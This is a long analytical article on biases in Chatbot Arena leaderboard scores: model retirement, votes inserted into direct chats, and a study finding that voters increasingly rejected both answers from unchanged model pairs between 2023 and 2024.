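Reweighting cannot replace missing comparisons. If X and Y were last compared when most prompts were easy, giving those battles more weight increases the influence of the old result but doesn't show how the models compare on current prompts. Reweighting can even enlarge the error. In the simplified simulation above, retiring D gave B a false lead of about 21 points over A. If weights make every pair count equally, that lead grows to about 56 points, because B's outdated wins over D count for more. This is an artificial case, and on other data the weights could shrink an error instead.

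Yet Arena states in its policy that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". This is true if each model has a fixed true strength. Apart from small-sample effects, how often two models meet then affects only the precision of the scores, so the claim would hold even without reweighting. Arena's own researchers have been more careful about this condition. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) write that the score from a full refit converges to the true strengths "when such a θ∗ exists", where θ∗ is a fixed set of true strengths.

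If no such set exists but voters and prompts stay the same, the claim can be defended in a weaker sense. The weighted score then describes how a model does against its opponents when each pairing counts equally, and changing how often each pairing occurs doesn't change what the score describes. But this requires every pairing to have some chance of occurring. Retirement sets that chance to zero, and many pairs of models on the November 2026 board could never have met because one left before the other arrived. If prompts also change, "no matter how" is too strong.

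The direct remedy is to bring a retired model back for new battles, as LMSYS did with the March version of GPT-4 in 2023. Arena can do this with any open-weight model it is willing to host, but not with a proprietary model that its maker has switched off, so some old comparisons can't be updated.

Singh and colleagues also recommend retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each licence group, which would spread retirements more evenly but still leave the retired models with outdated records. They also want Arena to choose pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about the win rate, a rule that Arena's own researchers had proposed. Under that rule, a pair with 100 votes would come up about 30 times as often as an equally unpredictable pair with 1,000. This would improve the estimates for pairs with few votes. But the rule ignores when the votes were cast,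 so a pair with 1,000 votes from 2024 would look well measured even if the result had since reversed.

### Votes from direct chats

In May 2026 Arena changed the mix of prompts by starting to count votes from battles it inserts into direct chats, its ordinary one-model conversations. These votes date back to March. By late February, Arena was telling users on a help page that battles might occasionally appear in these chats and that they would return to the chat after voting (Arena, 2026).

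According to Arena, prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. The company welcomed the extra votes because they narrow the confidence intervals and settle the ranks sooner. But the extra votes also change the mix of tasks, so the narrower intervals apply to scores for that new mix.

Suppose that X and Y in the example are both still active, and that 20% of the votes between them now come from direct chats, which have harder prompts. X wins 54% of the ordinary battles and 39% of the direct-chat battles, or 51% overall, so its lead falls from 28 points to 7. If Arena had retired X before March 2026, the lead would have stayed at 28. Models on the same leaderboard can therefore have scores based on different kinds of prompts, depending on when they were retired.

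The voting rule also affects the scores, because Arena discards skips and every remaining direct-chat vote is decisive. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the better model led by 70 points. If direct chats add another 50 wins and 30 losses, and visitors skip where they would otherwise have declared a tie, the lead grows to about 79 points, even though voters' preferences haven't changed. For X and Y, this would work against the effect of the harder prompts, since dropping ties widens any existing gap.

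Arena applies its two corrections for these votes on the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left. If the left-hand answer won 52% of direct-chat battles between equal models, being on the left would give a model an advantage of about 14 points, and the fit would attribute those points to the position instead of the model. As long as the site places models at random, each benefits from this bias about equally often, so the correction probably makes little difference to the ranking.

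The other correction, which matters more, adjusts for the advantage a model has after answers from its own company, perhaps because it continues them more naturally. This advantage doesn't cancel out, because companies whose models people often choose for direct chats get it more often. Arena's correction estimates one average advantage for all companies, so if the true advantage varies between them, part of it will remain in the scores. The changelog doesn't give the size of either effect, so it is hard to judge how much bias the corrections removed.

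Neither correction adjusts for the longer and harder prompts. Arena has good reason to leave those in, because they reflect what people use the models for, but models retired before March 2026 were never tested on them.

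## Harsher verdicts on models that never changed

An old model can get harsher verdicts because voters expect more than they used to, even if its rivals and prompts stay the same. Arena's scores don't show whether voters found either answer good enough, so to detect this change a researcher needs individual votes collected over a long period on models that stayed the same.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found 1,260,967 such votes in the records of Chatbot Arena for their preprint, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They wanted to know whether AI assistants really get worse over time, as users often complain, or whether people become harder to please. From May 2023 to August 2024, voters rejected both answers more and more often, even when neither model had changed. When voters in 2024 did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at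 the start.

### Choosing the frozen models

The votes come from a log of almost 1.8 million battles that LMSYS released in August 2024 so that others could reproduce its leaderboard. For each battle, the log records the two models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and a scrambled identifier for the voter. It contains no prompt or answer text. LMSYS added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, so the study starts on 1 May.

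Chen and colleagues treated 106 of the 129 models in the log as frozen. These were 33 dated versions of commercial models, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B. The researchers left out the other 23 because their names could refer to different models at different times. These included the Vicuna models, which LMSYS had upgraded from version to version, and Mistral Medium.

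The frozen models met in 2,231 different pairings, which account for 70% of the battles. Because the votes are blind, a model's reputation for being out of date can't directly affect the verdict.

### Comparing each pair only with itself

The site-wide share of "both are bad" votes is a poor measure of voters' standards, because the models keep improving. Suppose voters reject both answers from an older pair of models in 20% of battles in January and 24% in March. A better pair joins in March with a rejection rate of 16%. By May, the older pair has left and the newer pair's rate has risen to 20%. If the two pairs have equally many battles in March, the site-wide share is 20% in all three months, although voters have become harsher, with each pair's rejection rate rising by 2 percentage points a month.

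Chen and colleagues avoided this problem with a regression that gives every pair its own starting level:

chance of "both are bad" = level of the pair + β × months since 1 May 2023

The pair's level accounts for how good its two models are, so β, the monthly change, depends only on how verdicts on the same pair shift over time. The researchers also allowed for weeks in which something affected all the votes at once, such as a news event or a site fault, and this more than doubled the margin of error.

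The regression also links pairs that were on the site at different times. In the example, it would estimate a rise of 8 points from January to May, although neither pair was on the site for that whole period. The actual estimate relies heavily on these links because half of the votes belong to pairs whose battles span 2.1 months or less.

### How fast rejections rose

Within the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% margin of about ±0.35. This is a large change, since the share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

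A simpler comparison without a regression gives a similar result. Fourteen frozen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the average rise was 1.5 points a month. With only 50 votes, a single pair's share has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the agreement among the fourteen is more convincing than any one result. However, they aren't fourteen independent tests, because some share a model and all cover much the same months.

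How far the standard moved in total is less clear. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately instead of fitting a straight line, the share for the same pair was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. A steady 1.71 points a month would have produced a total rise of about 26 points. The monthly estimates imply an average rise of 1.2 points a month, or 14 a year, whereas the paper quotes about 21 a year. The straight-line estimate gives the most weight to pairs with the most votes, and 92% of the votes came in 2024, when the share rose faster.

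The rise was also smaller, at 1.10 points a month, among pairs with battles spanning at least six months. These pairs account for under 3% of the votes and consist mostly of open models from 2023, so the smaller rise may just reflect the slower rise in that year.

Verdicts on a pair may also worsen as the pair gets older, whatever the date. Within one pair, date and age advance together, so a regression that gives every pair its own level can't separate a steady effect of date from a steady effect of age. If verdicts worsened quickly in a pair's first weeks and then levelled off, joining many short-lived pairs into one trend would exaggerate the total rise in harshness.

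The figures for the whole site suggest that age isn't the full explanation. The average rating of the models in battles rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024, on the researchers' own scale, which sets the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1000. A typical model from the last month would score about 78% against a typical model from the first, and models stronger than any on the site in May 2023 filled 80% of the places in August's battles. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles at the start and 20.6% at the end. If voters' standards and prompts had stayed the same and only the ageing of pairs had mattered, so many better models should have lowered that share considerably.

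### Steady choices between the two answers

The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. To see whether the remaining decisive votes still favored the same models, Chen and colleagues gave each model one Bradley–Terry rating for the whole period and looked at pairs rated at least 20 points apart. The higher-rated model won 66.7% of the decisive votes.

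From January to August 2024 this share showed no trend. The 95% interval for its total change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, while the share of rejections rose by about 14 percentage points. For a typical pair, a change of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 15 Elo points. The votes therefore rule out a large average shift in the gaps between models, but not a shift large enough to move a model a few places near the top of the November 2026 board. Some pairs could also have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

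The claim that the ranking held steady rests on votes from 2024, and the evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below. A fall from 72% to 67% would shrink the gap between two models from about 160 Elo points to 120. The straight-line trend over the whole period, +0.13 percentage points a month, doesn't show this fall because about nine tenths of the votes behind it are from 2024. Few people voted in those early months, and they judged a small set of early models, so the fall may not be typical of voters in general.

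### Did the prompts get harder?

The researchers re-estimated the trend in many ways to see whether something other than the voters could explain it. All 28 estimates in their main set of checks are positive, and all but one are statistically significant. The table shows some of these, along with separate estimates for individual voters.

| Votes compared | Monthly change in "both are bad" (points) | 95% margin |
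|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | +1.71 | ±0.35 |
| Adjusted for prompt and conversation | +1.57 | ±0.29 |
| Easy single-turn prompts in English | +1.30 | ±0.33 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | +1.41 | ±0.39 |
| Open-weight models | +2.12 | ±0.57 |
| Models with stable answer length | +1.16 | ±0.31 |
| Between major changes to the voting page | +2.61 | ±0.94 |
| Between any changes to the voting page | +1.03 | ±0.61 |
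| Same voter identifier | +1.90 | ±0.25 |
| Same identifier, same pair | +2.30 | ±1.33 |
| First recorded votes, by arrival date | +1.25 | ±0.25 |

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation. As people learn what AI models can do, they may bring problems that older models handle badly. A fixed pair of models would then produce more bad answers, even if voters' standards hadn't changed.

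LMSYS had used an AI model to label every prompt in the log with seven tags, such as complexity and domain knowledge. It labelled them all afterwards using the same written criteria, so a tag should mean the same on a 2023 prompt as on a 2024 one. Adjusting for these tags, the language, and whether the prompt involved code or mathematics lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Adjusting for prompt and conversation length lowered it a little more. The trend was positive in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 points a month in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

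On easy English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points a month, about a quarter less than in the full sample. Harder prompts might explain the difference, but the two sets of votes also have different mixes of models.

The tags are crude, so two prompts tagged as complex can differ greatly in difficulty. To judge how much this matters, the researchers calculated how strongly unrecorded features of the prompts would have to be linked to the trend to explain it away. Their main estimate is 36 times as strongly as the recorded features. That figure assumes that even a perfect description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes within pairs, compared with the 2.0% that the recorded features explain. If a perfect description explained 10%, the unrecorded features would need to be only 2.7 times as strong. If they were only as strong as the recorded ones, the trend would still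 be about 1 point a month. Harder prompts could plausibly explain some of the rise, but it's hard to attribute all of it to them.

The steady share of ties is also weak evidence against the prompt explanation. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty of prompts in 3,000 Arena battles. Draws were about 37% more likely when a prompt was very easy, presumably because both models could answer it well, while the closeness of the models' ratings made little difference. They don't separate ordinary ties from "both are bad" votes, so the comparison is rough. Still, if visitors had moved from easy prompts to hard ones, ordinary ties should probably have become rarer, and in the frozen pairs they didn't.

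The cleanest test would hold the prompt fixed. The log marks prompts that recur very often, and among those the rise was 1.61 points a month. But there were few such votes, and the margin of error was almost 2 points either way, so the true figure could be zero. Even this test doesn't fully fix the prompts, because the log doesn't record which recurring prompt a voter used.

### Could the models have changed after all?

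A company can change how a model behaves without changing its version, for example by editing its hidden instructions or the maximum length of its answers. Such changes often affect how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues checked the answer lengths of 40 frozen models.

Only eight passed as stable, including Mixtral 8x7B, which LMArena later used as an anchor, and the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Among the others, Llama 3 70B's answers became 5.9% longer every month, and those of Claude 3 Opus became 3.2% shorter. A shift in what people asked could also have caused these changes, because the check adjusted only for the opponent, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English.

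Among pairs of stable models, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than in the full sample. This suggests that changes in how companies ran their models, or in the prompts the models received, may have added to the main estimate. But the stable pairs provide only 42,103 votes and cover different models and periods, so the comparison can't show how much these changes added.

Checking answer length also wouldn't catch every change to a model. A host could switch to a cheaper, less precise copy that writes answers just as long but slightly worse. If this happened to only one model in a pair, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have moved, so both would have had to decline about equally. Nearly all the models would also have had to decline, because seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with the most usable votes had a significant rise in rejections in their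 own battles, and they came from competing companies. Most of the rise disappears when the researchers subtract the monthly changes in other models' battles, which suggests a shared cause.

### Website changes and a jump in the last week

The models all appeared on the same website, and LMSYS changed the code of its voting page 56 times during the study. Eleven of those changes were major. If a new layout had made "both are bad" easier to press, the share of those votes should have jumped when the layout appeared. The share moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, around the major changes, and by the same amount around 36 other dates that the researchers picked for comparison. The only two significant shifts at major changes were decreases.

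The trend also remains when the regression ignores differences between the periods before and after a change. It is 2.61 points a month within the periods between major changes, and 1.03 within the much shorter periods between any changes. Both are clearly above zero, but they differ so much that 1.71 looks more like a rough middle value than a precise rate. The dates of the changes are also approximate, because LMSYS may have put a change on the site some days after adding it to the public code.

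The most puzzling change came in the last week of the log, when the share of rejections on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points around 7 August 2024. At the same time, daily battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and a new OpenAI model, chatgpt-4o-latest, joined the site. Gradually rising expectations can't explain the jump, because at their average rate they would have taken about five months to produce it. A different crowd of visitors might explain it, or a change to the site that the public code doesn't record. There was a similar jump of 5.0 points in May 2024, when GPT-4o arrived.

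Leaving out the last week lowers the trend only to 1.56 points a month, so the jump didn't produce the trend. The jump matters more for the site-wide comparison. Monthly rejection shares ranged from 13.8% to 20.6%, with the highest in August 2024, and more than half of that month's data comes from after the jump. The claim that voters rejected answers about as often at the end as at the start therefore depends partly on when the log ends.

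### The same voters and new ones

Even if the voters are responsible for the harsher verdicts, each person may still judge as before. Enthusiasts may have come to Arena first and more critical people later, which would make the average vote harsher. Researchers who study online reviews often explain the falling ratings of unchanged products this way.

Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual voter identifiers. The 24,508 that appeared over at least a month account for 6% of the identifiers in the frozen-pair data but 29% of the votes. When the researchers compared each identifier's votes over time, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month, slightly more than in the full sample. In a stricter test, they compared verdicts by the same identifier on the same pair, more than a month apart, and found a rise of 2.30 points a month. That test used 11,642 votes from 1,292 identifiers, so the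 true figure could be from about 1 to 3.6.

However, LMSYS derived the identifiers from network addresses, and people in a university or office can share an address. If new students replace old ones at a shared address, the turnover can look like one voter changing their mind. The stricter test may be more exposed to this problem because, with more than 2,000 possible pairs, an ordinary visitor would seldom meet the same pair again a month later. The repeats probably come from very active voters and busy shared networks. The broader result doesn't depend on very active voters. When the researchers dropped the most active 1% of identifiers, the rise for the same identifier was still 1.83 points a month.

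Newcomers also became harsher. The researchers looked only at the first recorded vote from each identifier and found that rejections of the same pair of models rose by 1.25 points per month. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than one in May 2023. Some of these newcomers were surely earlier visitors with a new network address, and later arrivals may have been different kinds of people. But learning to use Arena can't be the main cause if first votes from people with no record on the site also became harsher.

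Experience on the site does seem to contribute to the rise. In the same month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than people with fewer. Adjusting the comparison within identifiers for the number of earlier votes lowers the monthly rise from 1.90 points to 1.50, which is fairly close to the figure for newcomers. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from something that affected people whether or not they had been voting.

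### What made voters harsher

Chen and colleagues found no sign that meeting a single strong model makes voters more likely to reject both answers in their next battle. Better AI would be a natural explanation for the harsher verdicts, since someone who has just read an excellent answer might be less patient with the next two. The site chooses which models a visitor meets, so the test was close to an experiment. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 points stronger, rejections were 0.11 points lower, which is within the margin of error. When each identifier was compared with itself, they were 0.25 points lower. The test leaves out people who stopped after one battle, perhaps because they were disappointed.

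It is harder to test whether voters' standards rise slowly as they experience better models. In months when the average model on Arena was 100 points stronger, voters were 7.3 percentage points more likely to reject the same frozen pair. But average strength rose almost in a straight line over time (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily from 2023 to 2024, such as the number of people using AI at work, would fit the votes equally well. The log doesn't record which other AI systems a voter had used. A "both are bad" vote also doesn't show whether the voter demands more or has learned to spot errors.

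The study therefore supports the narrow conclusion that verdicts on unchanged pairs became harsher on Arena during these months, and that changes in the voters were the most likely main cause. The explanation for why the voters changed is a reasonable guess. Arena's visitors chose to spend their time comparing AI models, so the general public's expectations may have risen more slowly, or not at all.

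### Later evidence

The preprint is recent, and no one seems to have published an independent replication or a detailed criticism of it. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, repeats the main figures without checking them. It also claims that people stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones, but the decisive votes in 2024 show the opposite.

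*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) used a different method and found a comparable change in human judges, in this case scientific peer reviewers. It compares 124,000 reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with scores from an automated rater whose instructions stayed the same. Reviewers used to give somewhat higher scores to papers with elaborate vocabulary, but that link disappeared, with the coefficient falling from +0.142 to −0.015. The automated rater's coefficient stayed at about 0.08. Both judged the same papers, so the reviewers' standard must have changed. The study doesn't replicate the Arena result, since it concerns one feature of writing and not a general demand for quality, but its method would suit Arena well.

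An unchanged AI judge could rate Arena battles from both 2023 and 2024. If it found both answers inadequate about as often in each year, while people rejected both more often in 2024, harder prompts and worse answers would be poor explanations for the increase. The judge would need to be consistent but not necessarily right. The full log contains no text to rate, but LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 conversations with votes in July 2023, and the 106,000 text battles that Tang and colleagues used come from the summer of 2024. Comparing the same pairs of frozen models in both sets would hardly be possible, because only two frozen models, the March and June versions of GPT-4, appeared in battles both before mid-July 2023 and after May 2024. An AI judge avoids this problem by rating the answers directly, whichever models wrote them.

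The most useful public data for the period after August 2024 is LMArena's (2025) set of 140,000 votes, collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025. It includes "both are bad" votes and full conversations. If rejections were still rising by 1.7 points a month, the rejection share for a fixed pair of models should have risen by more than 5 points in that time, which would be easy to detect with so many votes.

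Such a rise would be hard to explain, because LMArena introduced its new interface on 27 May, in the middle of the period, and hard prompts and coding became more common. The main fields in the data identify each session but not the voter, so researchers couldn't follow the same people for months. They couldn't easily match prompts either, because prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*.

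The new votes would also be hard to connect to the old series. Singh and colleagues found that most public models were nearly inactive by spring 2025, so few of the frozen pairs from 2024 can have gathered many new votes. Arena's leaderboard history covers the missing months but contains no individual votes. Outside researchers would need Arena to release more individual votes to learn whether voters kept becoming harsher after August 2024.

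## Why approval can fall while the ranking holds

People can come to think less of two models without changing their minds about which is better, as Chatbot Arena's voters did in 2024. This can happen because voters judge whether either answer is good enough separately from which one is better.

### A threshold for acceptance

Chen and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A voter sees two answers with perceived qualities q_A and q_B, and has an acceptance threshold r. The voter presses "both are bad" if

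max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise votes for the better answer. Only the better answer has to reach the threshold, so a vote for A doesn't show whether B was acceptable too.

The table lists ten invented battles between models A and B, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10. The last two columns give the votes at thresholds of 5 and 6.

| Battle | Quality of A | Quality of B | Vote at threshold 5 | Vote at threshold 6 |
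|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | A | A |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | B | B |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | A | Both are bad |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | A | A |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | B | Both are bad |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | Both are bad | Both are bad |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | A | A |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | A | Both are bad |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | B | B |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | A | A |

At the lower threshold, A wins six battles, B wins three, and the voter rejects both answers once. At the higher threshold, A wins four, B wins two, and the voter rejects both answers four times. A wins two thirds of the decisive votes at both thresholds, even though rejections quadruple. The voter still prefers A's answer in battles 3 and 8 and B's in battle 5, but those preferences are no longer recorded because the voter now rejects both answers.

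The Arena log fits this explanation in one respect. Voters rejected both answers in 20.4% of battles between the weakest third of frozen pairs and 14.5% of battles between the strongest third, as expected if a better pair is more likely to produce at least one acceptable answer. The rejection rate rose by a similar amount each month in both groups, 1.63 percentage points for the weakest third and 1.75 for the strongest.

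The model leaves out ordinary ties. If voters declare a tie when two acceptable answers are about equally good, a higher threshold should turn some ties into rejections as well. If the shares of ties and decisive votes had fallen in proportion to their size, ties would have fallen by about 0.4 points a month. Chen and colleagues estimate a monthly fall of 0.09 points, plus or minus about 0.43, so the data are compatible with a fall of 0.4 points or with none.

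### When the lost battles aren't typical

A's share held steady in the example because A had won two of the three battles that dropped out, the same proportion as in the rest. Suppose the two models' quality scores were swapped in battles 5 and 10. At the lower threshold, A would still win six battles and B three. At the higher threshold, each would win three. A's share of decisive votes would fall from 67% to 50%, and its Elo lead from 120 points to zero, although the voter had not changed their mind about any pair of answers.

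How typical the lost battles are depends on how the quality of the answers varies. One standard derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula takes the quality of an answer to be the model's strength plus a random amount from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If the strengths are a and b, then among battles whose better answer has any given quality m,

wins for A : wins for B = e^a : e^b

The ratio doesn't depend on m. Model A wins the same share of battles whether the better answer is barely passable or excellent, so a higher threshold can't change A's share of decisive votes.

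If answer quality follows an ordinary bell curve, the stronger model wins slightly more often in battles where the better answer is excellent. Raising the threshold below which voters reject both answers therefore slightly increases its share of decisive votes. For a model that voters would prefer two thirds of the time if they never rejected both answers, an increase in rejections from 17% to 31% would raise that share by about one percentage point. A change that small could easily be undetectable in the Arena data from 2024.

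Hard prompts could have a larger effect. Suppose again that X beats Y on 60% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones, but that visitors always bring equal numbers of each. At first, voters reject both answers on 10% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones. Later, they reject both on 20% and 60%. X's share of the decisive votes rises from 47% to 50%, which erases a deficit of about 22 points. This happens because rejections increase more on hard prompts, so a larger share of the decisive votes comes from easy ones.

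The threshold model alone therefore doesn't guarantee a steady ranking, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They base their prediction on psychological research into how people judge things one at a time and how they compare them side by side.

### Why the standard might rise

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed in *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964) that people judge things against a reference level that combines their past experiences. As they encounter better things, the reference level rises, and something that once seemed good begins to seem ordinary.

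If a voter's reference level were a simple average of the quality of the answers they had read, it would be 50 after 20 answers averaging 50. One answer of quality 90 would raise it only to about 52, but several months of using better assistants could raise it much more. This fits the finding that voters became harsher over the months but not immediately after seeing a strong model's answer.

According to Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965), the label people give something, such as "good" or "bad", depends on where it falls between the worst and best examples they have encountered, and on how many of those examples it beats. Suppose an answer has a quality of 6. It lies two thirds of the way up the range for someone who has seen answers from 2 to 8, but only a third of the way up for someone who has seen answers from 4 to 10. It probably also beats fewer of the answers the second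 person has seen, so that person is more likely to call it bad.

Under this theory, even one answer could noticeably change a person's ratings if it was the best they had ever seen. If someone's best example went from 8 to 10, an answer they had placed two thirds of the way up the range would immediately drop to halfway. Arena showed no immediate effect, but that doesn't rule this out, because most voters had probably already seen a strong model somewhere else.

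Richard Oliver published expectation-confirmation theory in 1980 to explain customer satisfaction, and Anol Bhattacherjee applied it to computer systems in 2001. People are satisfied when a product performs as well as they expected, and disappointment usually affects satisfaction more than a pleasant surprise does. Researchers normally use the theory to study what people expect of one product and how those expectations change as they use it. On Arena, the models are anonymous, so voters can't compare an answer with what they expected from that model. The theory can explain the harsher verdicts only if people also form expectations about AI assistants in general.

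Chen and colleagues predict from this general standard that ratings of unchanged products should fall fastest where competing products improve fastest. Phones, cameras and kitchen knives would make an informative test, since a good knife from ten years ago has had much less new competition than a good phone of the same age. The Arena data can't provide such a test because they cover only one kind of product.

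### Why side-by-side choices should be steadier

A choice between two answers doesn't require a remembered standard. In L. L. Thurstone's account of comparative judgment, from 1927, each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and people choose the item with the stronger impression. In the version that Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, use, the chance of preferring A is

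P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

where s_A and s_B are the average impressions, σ is how much each impression varies, ρ is how closely the two impressions vary together, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. The acceptance threshold doesn't appear in the formula. If a demanding voter marks both answers down by the same amount, the difference is unchanged, and so is the choice.

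Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater argued in 2005 that even judgments that seem absolute are comparisons with things a person has recently encountered. Someone judging a single answer has to supply the comparison from memory, so it changes with experience, whereas someone judging a battle has the other answer on the screen. This would explain why people's ratings depend more on context than their side-by-side choices do. It doesn't as easily explain why the previous battle has no effect, since a strong answer from a minute ago should be an obvious comparison. Perhaps answers to different prompts are too different to compare in this way.

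Comparisons also depend on context, because it matters which models meet even if voters' general standards don't affect their choice between two answers. Suppose A's average impression is one σ above B's. If the two impressions vary independently, A wins 76% of the time. If their correlation ρ is 0.5, A wins 84%, because much of the variation affects both answers equally and the remaining difference is easier to see. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern in the same Arena log. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

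### Higher standards or closer reading?

More rejections don't necessarily mean that voters have raised their threshold. They may have learned to check sources, test code and notice confident mistakes, so that the same answers now seem worse to them. If closer reading lowers the perceived quality of both answers by c, the voter rejects them when

max(q_A − c, q_B − c) < r

which is the same condition as max(q_A, q_B) < r + c. Lowering both qualities by one point produces exactly the same votes as raising the threshold by one point. The Arena data can't separate these explanations, and Chen and colleagues use "pickier" for both.

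Closer reading could also change which answer people prefer. In battle 4 of the table, A's answer has a quality of 8 and B's has 7. If a careful voter notices an invented source in A's answer and takes off three points, B wins. The steady choices in 2024 therefore suggest that any closer reading lowered the scores of stronger and weaker models by about the same amount on average. Large effects on some pairs could still have cancelled out across the log.

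If voters reject more answers because they have become better at spotting errors, their newer verdicts are more accurate, and the older ones were too generous. If they see the same flaws as before but tolerate fewer of them, neither set of verdicts is more accurate.

Voters may also have changed how they use the buttons. Someone who thinks both answers are poor but A's is less poor could honestly press either "Model A is better" or "Both are bad". In the threshold model, they always press "Both are bad". If more people came to do so, rejections would rise even if people read the answers just as closely and had the same standards. The shift could appear even among first-time voters, since later newcomers may have interpreted the buttons differently than earlier ones did.

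Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that could separate these explanations, in which people are shown answers with known flaws. If participants also marked the flaws they noticed, researchers could check whether they were finding more of them or tolerating fewer. Asking separately which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable would remove the ambiguity about the buttons.

### When ratings rise instead

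Absolute ratings can become more lenient as well as harsher. In their 2022 paper, *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labor market where people hire and rate freelancers. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work. Prospective employers could therefore learn less from a high score than before.

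Employers have reasons to rate freelancers leniently. A low public score can make it harder for a freelancer to find work, and the employer may have dealt with that person for weeks. Once most workers have nearly perfect scores, even a slightly lower score can look like a serious complaint, which puts more pressure on the next employer to be generous. An Arena voter judges an anonymous program and has little reason to be lenient.

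People who review products online can usually see earlier ratings before they write their own, and research by Wendy Moe and David Schweidel (2012) suggests that those ratings affect who decides to post. Arena's voters don't see how other people judged the same two answers, so this kind of influence can't explain their harsher verdicts. The labor-market result supports the claim that the meaning of an absolute rating can drift, but not that it must drift towards harshness.

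### How rejections can shrink a lead

Arena ranks models by their relative strength, but a change in absolute standards can still affect the leaderboard if the calculation treats "both are bad" as a tie, with half a win for each model. Such a vote then counts as evidence that the two models are equally strong, although the voter said only that neither answer was good enough.

The following table uses hypothetical numbers, not Arena's measured scores. The stronger model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and 19% of votes are ordinary ties. Rejections rise from 17% to 31%, so decisive votes fall from 64% to 50%.

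| How the calculation treats the votes | Lead with 17% rejections | Lead with 31% rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Ties and rejections both count as half a win each | 75 points | 58 points |
| Ties count as half a win each, rejections dropped | 91 points | 86 points |
| Only decisive votes count | 120 points | 120 points |

In the first row, the stronger model starts with 42.7 wins per 100 votes plus half of the other 36, or 60.7, which gives it a rating lead of 75 points. After rejections rise, it has 33.3 wins plus half of the other 50, or 58.3, and its lead falls to 58 points. The assumed fall in decisive votes is about as large as the fall within frozen pairs between January and August 2024, when the share of decisive votes dropped by almost 2 percentage points a month.

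For leads of this size, counting ties as half-wins gives a lead roughly equal to the lead without ties multiplied by the share of decisive votes. On the November 2026 leaderboard, about a quarter of the leading models' votes were ties. The top model led by 36 points without ties, and three quarters of that is 27 points, close to its 29-point lead in the ordinary table.

Another check comes from Bakshi and colleagues, who compared how one-sided votes were between versions of the same model and between unrelated models. On decisive votes alone, results between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as one-sided as the models' scores implied, relative to unrelated pairs. Counting ties as half-wins reduced the figure to 1.19. Only 56% of votes between versions were decisive, compared with 65% between unrelated models. Multiplying 1.37 by 56/65 gives 1.18, so the half-win rule accounts for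 almost all of the reduction.

### How Arena counts these votes

Arena's early Elo ratings counted a rejection of both answers as a tie. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a participant quotes rating code that gives model A 0.5 for both "tie" and "tie (bothbad)" votes. The participant first assumes that these votes have no effect, then realises that they pull the two models' scores together.

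The Bradley–Terry calculation kept the rule that a tie counts as half a win for each model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, explain that Chatbot Arena entered each decisive vote twice and each tie once as a win and once as a loss. They don't mention "both are bad" votes separately. Bakshi and colleagues also describe half-wins as Arena's method, and they clearly include "both are bad" votes among their ties. They count 35% of votes between unrelated models as ties, but ordinary ties make up only about 19% of the log and "both are bad" votes another 17%.

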